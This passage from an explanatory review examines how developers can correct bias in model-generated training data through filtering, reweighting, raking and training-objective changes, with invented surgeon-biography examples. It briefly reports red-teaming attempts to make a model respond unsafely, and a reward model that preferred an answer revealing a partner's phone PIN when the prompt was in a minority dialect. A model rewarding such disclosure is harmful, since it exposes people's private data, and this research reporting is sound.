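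Agreement with human scorers shows better signs of a benefit for particular groups. With the largest set of generated essays, it rose from 0.806 to 0.834 for Asian pupils and from 0.808 to 0.825 for Black pupils, but it did not rise for Hispanic pupils. Only 98 of the test essays were by Asian pupils, so the result for that group is uncertain. The researchers also used the test essays to choose the best version of each scoring model, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on new essays.

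The incorrect guesses seem to have produced better training data, but those sets were more than twice as large. The study also did not compare this method with repeating the real essays from small groups, or with adding generated essays by "White" pupils. Either comparison could show whether the improvement had anything to do with race.

Greco and colleagues also report a possible benefit for older people. The Japanese company APTO used Nemotron-Personas to imitate elderly users in 100 attempts to make a model respond unsafely. After safety training, successful attempts fell from six to none. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and safety training without the personas might have worked just as well.

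### What the model still supplies

Most of these methods control how often a group appears, but the model still determines most of what is written about it. Suppose 60% of a generator's biographies of women surgeons dwell on resilience. If 146 of 1,000 surgeons are women, about 88 biographies dwell on it, and if the developer raises the number of women to 500, about 300 do. The classifier is then trained on more women surgeons, but also on much more evidence that resilience distinguishes them. Flattening grows in the same way, because the extra biographies may repeat a few career paths.

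Nemotron-Personas has the same limit. The census can supply a realistic number of women surgeons of each age in each region, but it doesn't record how they describe their work, so a language model writes those descriptions. Seeding and swapping correct more of the imbalance because they bring in real text, but a model that rewrites the text can reintroduce its own biases.

The developer can also leave fewer decisions to the model by choosing the facts of each career in advance. For each woman surgeon, the program could select a training route, an employer, an operation and a senior post from real careers, and the prompt could require all four. Grace Mensah's biography would then have to include where she trained. This works only if the developer has enough real careers to draw from. For a group with a few dozen real biographies, collecting more from its members may help more than generating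 thousands.

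## Correcting the data and the training afterwards

Even with careful control of the generator, some biographies will have the wrong label, repeat one another or portray the group as an outsider imagines it. The developer can discard texts, weight some more heavily, or change how the next model learns from them. These methods only work with existing text, so they can't add careers that are missing from the biographies.

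### Discarding faulty examples

The easiest texts to discard are those with definite faults, such as copies, or biographies of "surgeons" that describe physiotherapists. A program can find copies, but judging whether a text is authentic requires readers from the group it represents.

In Deas and colleagues' review of African American Language, three native speakers agreed well about whether a text had recognisable features of the language (κ = 0.747) and whether a native speaker had probably written it (κ = 0.619), but no better than chance about stereotypes. If a developer discarded every text that one reader considered stereotyped, the texts that remained would depend heavily on who the reader was. Readers might agree more on more concrete questions, such as whether a biography says where the surgeon trained.

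Some faults appear only in the whole set. One biography that mentions resilience may be fine, but suppose that 300 of 500 generated biographies of women surgeons mention it, compared with 10% of human-written ones. To match the human rate, the developer could keep the 200 that don't mention it and only 22 of those that do. This would discard 278 biographies, so rewriting or regenerating some of them may be better.

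Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, show that scoring examples one at a time can also miss how useful they are together. They built sets ("groups") of 5,120 model-written texts with nearly the same average individual score, then measured how training on each set changed a small model. The effects varied much more than the scores. Choosing sets by their measured effect improved results on three tests without multiple-choice answers by 16.9% relative to the starting model, compared with 6.3% for choosing by individual scores. Most of the advantage came from one reading test, and without it the improvements were 5.4% and 2.8%.

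### Curation by how a model learns

Reading every text in a large dataset is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to detect faulty examples automatically. According to *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) sorted human-written examples by how confidently a model predicted them during training. In *Curated LLM*, Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to generated data, such as hospital patient records.

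They train a classifier on 20 to 200 real records and save copies of it as it learns. Each copy then estimates the probability that a generated record's label is correct. If pₑ is the estimate from copy e, and there are E copies, the record's scores are

confidence = (1/E) Σ pₑ and uncertainty = (1/E) Σ pₑ(1 − pₑ).

They discard a record if both scores are low, which means that the classifier consistently gave the label a low probability. If three copies give the label probabilities of 5%, 10% and 3%, the confidence is 0.06 and the uncertainty is about 0.06, so they discard the record. If the probabilities are 40%, 50% and 60%, the confidence is 0.5 and they keep the record.

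The confidence threshold is 0.2, and the uncertainty threshold is three quarters of the range of uncertainties in the dataset. The uncertainty condition probably makes little difference. If the uncertainties run from 0 to 0.25, the widest possible range, the uncertainty threshold is about 0.19. A record with a confidence below 0.2 can't have an uncertainty above 0.16, so in that case the method discards every such record.

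Seedat and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table shows results for two datasets with 20 real records each.

| Training data | Brazilian Covid patients | Incomes in the Adult dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4's records | 73.8% | 50.4% |
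| GPT-4's records after curation | 73.9% | 71.5% |

Curation made little difference to the Covid records, which were already useful. It improved the income records, which had been worthless, but the 20 real records alone would still have been a better training set. Across datasets, the classifiers did worse when curation had discarded a larger fraction of the records. A high discard rate therefore suggests problems in the whole dataset, including the records that were kept.

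The Covid records that GPT-4 generated improved accuracy most for some small groups. For five of them, it rose by 3.9 to 8.7 percentage points over training on the real records alone. But the researchers picked the five groups with the largest gains, and the gains came from generating records, not curating them.

They tested whether curation reduces bias in a simulation with 20 correct records and 1,000 generated records in which they had reversed one group's labels. A classifier trained on all the generated records was 76.7% accurate, and the rate at which it recognised each class differed between groups by about 90 percentage points. After curation, accuracy was 91.3% and the differences were 13 and 8 points. Training on the 20 correct records alone gave 90.0% accuracy and differences of 17 and 7 points, so the curated data added little beyond the records used to curate it.

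Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the real records are unbiased. The simulation was also favourable because the same rule predicted the correct label in both groups. Women surgeons' biographies may give different clues to their profession than men's, and a classifier trained on few of them may reject correct labels.

### When a filter removes the wrong texts

Suppose a developer has 500 generated biographies of women surgeons and 500 of men surgeons, with 50 wrong labels in each set. The developer filters both sets with a classifier trained mostly on men's biographies.

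| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels removed | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct labels removed | 110 of 450 | 10 of 450 |
| Biographies left | 350 | 450 |
| Correct labels among those left | 97.1% | 97.8% |

After filtering, the labels are more accurate for both groups, but women's share has fallen from 50% to 43.8%. The 110 good biographies that the filter removed are probably the ones least like men's. Generating 100 more women's biographies and filtering them the same way would restore most of the number but not the variety.

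Other researchers use the same signal to choose which examples to keep. Coreset selection looks for a small subset that represents a whole dataset, and according to *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), the usual advice is to keep the hardest examples. Some methods use a model's errors to identify minority groups. A low confidence score can therefore mean a wrong label or a valid example from a group that was rare in the classifier's training data. The developer can find out which by comparing discard rates between groups and having members of the group read a sample of the discarded texts.

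Reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, can also serve as filters. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. When a rule-based program translated the prompts and answers into African American Language, the models chose the preferred answer less often, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model gave the higher score to a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's phone PIN, but to the answer that revealed the PIN when the prompt was in African American Language. Such a filter could keep bad examples in minority dialects and remove good ones.

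All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. However, on 2,365 African American Language texts paired with human translations into mainstream English, six models significantly favoured the translations and nine the originals. Many of the models may simply score originals higher than translations. Most of these texts were tweets, which the models scored without a prompt, so this test doesn't settle the matter either.

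Standard pre-training filters favour structured, factual text over social conversation, according to *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), a study of generated social media comments. *Less is More* (2025) points out that developers also have to tune a cut-off for every filter that produces a score. A cut-off that gives the best average result may be too strict for a small group.

### Reweighting and raking

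Reweighting keeps every text but changes how much each one counts. During training, the developer multiplies the error on each text by a weight:

weight = target share / actual share.

If a dataset has 800 majority and 200 minority texts and the two groups should count equally, each majority text gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each minority text gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each group's weights then add up to 500.

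The cost is that a few texts now have a large influence. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted texts would give an equally precise average:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

After weighting, the 1,000 texts carry about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. Only 200 of the texts are about the minority, and weighting amplifies any faults in them. If 60 of the 200 dwell on resilience, they now count as 150. Weights also have little effect if a large model learns to fit every training text almost perfectly, because almost no error remains for the weights to multiply.

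The developer often wants to balance several attributes but knows only the target for each one separately. Raking adjusts the weights to match one attribute's target, then the next, and repeats until the weights match every target. The table shows 1,000 invented biographies of surgeons, where the targets are for half the surgeons to be women and half to be under 50.

| | Original number | After matching gender | After matching age | After repeating until both match |
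|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 150 | 375 | 300 | 317 |
| Women 50 and over | 50 | 125 | 167 | 183 |
| Men under 50 | 400 | 250 | 200 | 183 |
| Men 50 and over | 400 | 250 | 333 | 317 |

The final weights meet both targets, but 63% of the women are under 50, compared with 37% of the men. In the original biographies, the odds of being under 50 were three times as high for women as for men, and raking preserves this ratio. A hiring model trained on the weighted biographies could still learn that senior surgeons are men.

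The developer can remove the link by weighting each of the four combinations to count as 250 biographies. The effective sample size then falls to 505, compared with 597 under raking, because each older woman's biography now counts five times. This weighting also requires at least one biography for every combination, because a combination with no biographies has nothing to weight.

Song and Hong tried both methods on the million invented South Koreans in NVIDIA's dataset. Raking reduced the total variation distance from the April 2026 register from 0.0181 to 0.0073, and weighting each combination of sex, age and province reduced it to zero by design. Both methods lost almost no precision because the dataset was already close to the target. Song and Hong stress that neither method changes differences within a combination. In simulated Korean election polls that they cite, weighting by region,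 sex and age alone barely reduced the systematic bias. Similarly, weights can correct the number of older women surgeons without making their biographies more accurate.

### Li and colleagues' three corrections

Li and colleagues tried to correct the effects of generated data during fine-tuning. They designed one correction for each of their proposed explanations for these effects: values that don't match people's, unbalanced groups, and generated text that differs from human text.

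**A warning sentence.** Researchers put a sentence before each generated text warning that it may contain bias, without specifying the bias, hoping that the model would be less influenced by the text. The warning may work by marking which texts are generated, so that the model associates their patterns only with the warning. Comparing it with a neutral sentence such as "This text comes from collection B" would show whether the word "bias" matters.

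The researchers masked the text by replacing names and words for cultures with "[MASK]" and changing "he" and "she" to "they". This stops the model from linking the text directly to a group but leaves the rest unchanged, so Grace Mensah's biography would still mention warmth and resilience. Masking can also defeat the purpose of generating data. If a developer adds 500 biographies of women surgeons and then masks their gender, the biographies no longer identify the surgeons as women.

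**A loss that matches averages.** They added a term to the training loss that penalises the difference between the average embedding of human text and that of generated text:

L = (E_human[φ(x, y)] − E_generated[φ(x, y)])².

Here φ(x, y) is the model's embedding of a question x and its answer y, E is the average over all such pairs, and the square means the squared distance between the two averages. Training doesn't change the texts, so the model can reduce this loss only by changing how it represents them.

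Two sets of texts can have the same average and still be very different. Suppose each biography is represented by one number. Half the human-written ones are at −1 and half at +1, while every generated one is at 0. Both averages are 0, so the loss is zero, even though the generated biographies are all alike. Opposite errors can also cancel. If the generated women's biographies are too high by 1 and the men's too low by 1, the overall average may still be right. Matching the spread as well as the average would detect the first problem, and matching the averages separately for each group and profession would detect the second.

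The table summarises the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt types are the same as in the main experiment. Contrastive prompts compare two people, and contextual prompts describe one.

| Task | Warning sentence | Masking | Matching averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising women's professions | Best overall, but sometimes weak when 5% of the data was generated | Weakest | Strong with contrastive explicit and neutral prompts |
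| Recommending salaries | Helped at every generated share with three prompt types | Weaker than the others | Helped in nearly all cases |
| Choosing whom to hire | Small improvement at 5% | Weaker than the others | Clear improvement at 5% to 20% |
| Detecting biased or abusive content | Limited improvement | Small effects, mainly at 5% | Helped with contrastive explicit prompts |
| Avoiding negative adjectives in stories | Helped only with contrastive explicit prompts | Helped in a few cases at 5% and 10% | Slight improvement with intersectional prompts |

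When half the data was generated, some hiring and salary results were still slightly worse after matching averages than without any generated data. Matching averages also did little for cultural questions that differed from the human data only in the answers, because their embeddings were already close to those of the human data.

These results probably make the corrections look better than they are. Li and colleagues mostly tested the corrections on the prompt types for which generated data had done the most harm, and in the hiring task they chose the candidates the same way. Some of that harm was probably partly due to chance, so it would tend to shrink in a second run even without a correction. The p-values for the three corrections are between 0.02 and 0.05, which is weak evidence given how many combinations the researchers tried.

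For professions, they report accuracy after the corrections for women but not for men, so their results don't show how the corrections changed the equal opportunity gap.

The researchers tried to reverse a fall in the salaries GPT-4o-mini recommended for men and in how often it chose them for jobs. The warning sentence and masking both raised the recommended salaries in almost every case. But the fall had brought men's and women's salaries closer together, so reversing it could make them less equal again. Masking also led the model to choose more men for jobs, although a gap in women's favour remained. The warning sentence clearly affected hiring only when the prompts were neutral or stated a person's traits directly.

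Li and colleagues conclude that corrections during fine-tuning aren't enough for subtle biases, and that developers also need to design the generation process carefully.

### Changing the training mix and the objective

The developer can also limit how much generated text the model is trained on, using the bound γε from Ma and colleagues' equations. If generated and human text differ by at most ε = 0.4 and the developer will accept a distance of 0.05 for the whole mixture, the generated share γ should be at most 12.5%. For repeated rounds, the developer can use Taori and Hashimoto's δ/(1 − γ) in the same way. If the distortion δ is 3 percentage points per round and the developer will accept 10 points in total, γ should be at most 70%.

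A limit on the generated share of the whole dataset can fail to protect a minority group. If 500 of 10,000 real biographies are about a minority and the developer generates 500 more, the generated share is only 4.8% overall but 50% for the minority. A better rule sets a minimum number of human-written texts and a maximum generated share for each group, and if possible for each profession. For some tasks, a large amount of generated text can be acceptable. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, an emotion classifier trained on a little human data plus generated comments performed nearly as well as one trained on the full human dataset.

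Another option is to change what the model tries to minimise. Suppose two possible models make these average errors on a dataset with 800 majority and 200 minority texts:

| | Majority error | Minority error | Average over texts | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training selects model A because it has the lower average error over all texts. An objective that weights groups equally, or minimises the error of the worst-off group, selects model B. But if the minority's error is high because its generated texts are mislabelled, a worst-group objective puts the most weight on fitting those wrong labels, so the developer should correct them first.

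Reducing differences between groups can make a model less accurate. *AIM-Fair* (2025) trained image classifiers on balanced generated images, which made them fairer but less accurate because the images differed from real ones. Adding generated images to the real ones slightly raised accuracy but did little for fairness. The most successful method trained a model on real images, then used generated ones to adjust only selected parts of it. The model stayed as accurate and became considerably fairer, a better result than adjusting the whole model. Whether the method works as well for generated text is an open question.

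### Repairing the corpus

Only someone who trains the generator can correct its pre-training corpus. Doing so could help everyone who later uses the model, but it is expensive, and post-training may change the result. The retraining experiments with altered pronouns and balanced sentences suggest that correcting the corpus can work, although the researchers didn't test the resulting models as generators of training data.

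The developer could start by changing the filters. Dropping C4's blocklist, for example, would restore many documents in African American Language. But Deas and colleagues found that annotators judged texts inappropriate or stereotyped more often in the version of C4 without the blocklist.

New sources may help more, because everyday conversation is scarce online. Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of African American Language in choosing sources, and ensuring that corpora for medical and legal models retain representative examples. They also warn that collecting a community's text without consent can threaten people's privacy, and that adding unrepresentative text can spread a caricature. Understanding a dialect is a different goal from writing in it. Deas and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in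 mainstream English.

### What to try first, and when to stop

It makes sense to begin with the corrections that are cheapest to check:

1. Set aside human-written test biographies with enough people from every group, and train several models on human text alone for comparison.
2. Remove copies and wrong labels from the generated data, and have members of each group read samples of what the filter kept and discarded.
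3. Count the groups again, and collect or generate texts to fill any gaps. Use weights for the small differences that remain.
4. Train with several generated shares, keeping a minimum of human text for each group.
5. If a group still does worse, try a group-aware objective, then Li and colleagues' corrections.
6. If the same fault keeps returning and the developer controls the generator's pre-training, repair the corpus.

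The developer should stop using a dataset that, even after these corrections, makes the model worse for any group than human text alone would. Average quality can't replace this test, because the gap between women and men can widen while general performance stays about the same, as in Proskurina and colleagues' first round. Measuring only the gap isn't enough either. The table shows invented results for three datasets, tested on equal numbers of women and men.

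| Training data | Women recognised | Men recognised | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 82% | 88% | 6 points | 85% |
| With dataset A | 80% | 92% | 12 points | 86% |
| With dataset B | 79% | 80% | 1 point | 79.5% |
| With dataset C | 86% | 88% | 2 points | 87% |

Dataset A has a better average than human text alone, and dataset B has the smallest gap, but both make the model worse at recognising women, so only dataset C passes. Because small changes can be due to chance, the developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, for example 2 percentage points. If the 95% confidence interval for any group includes a larger loss, the dataset hasn't passed, and the developer needs more test biographies or more training runs before using it.
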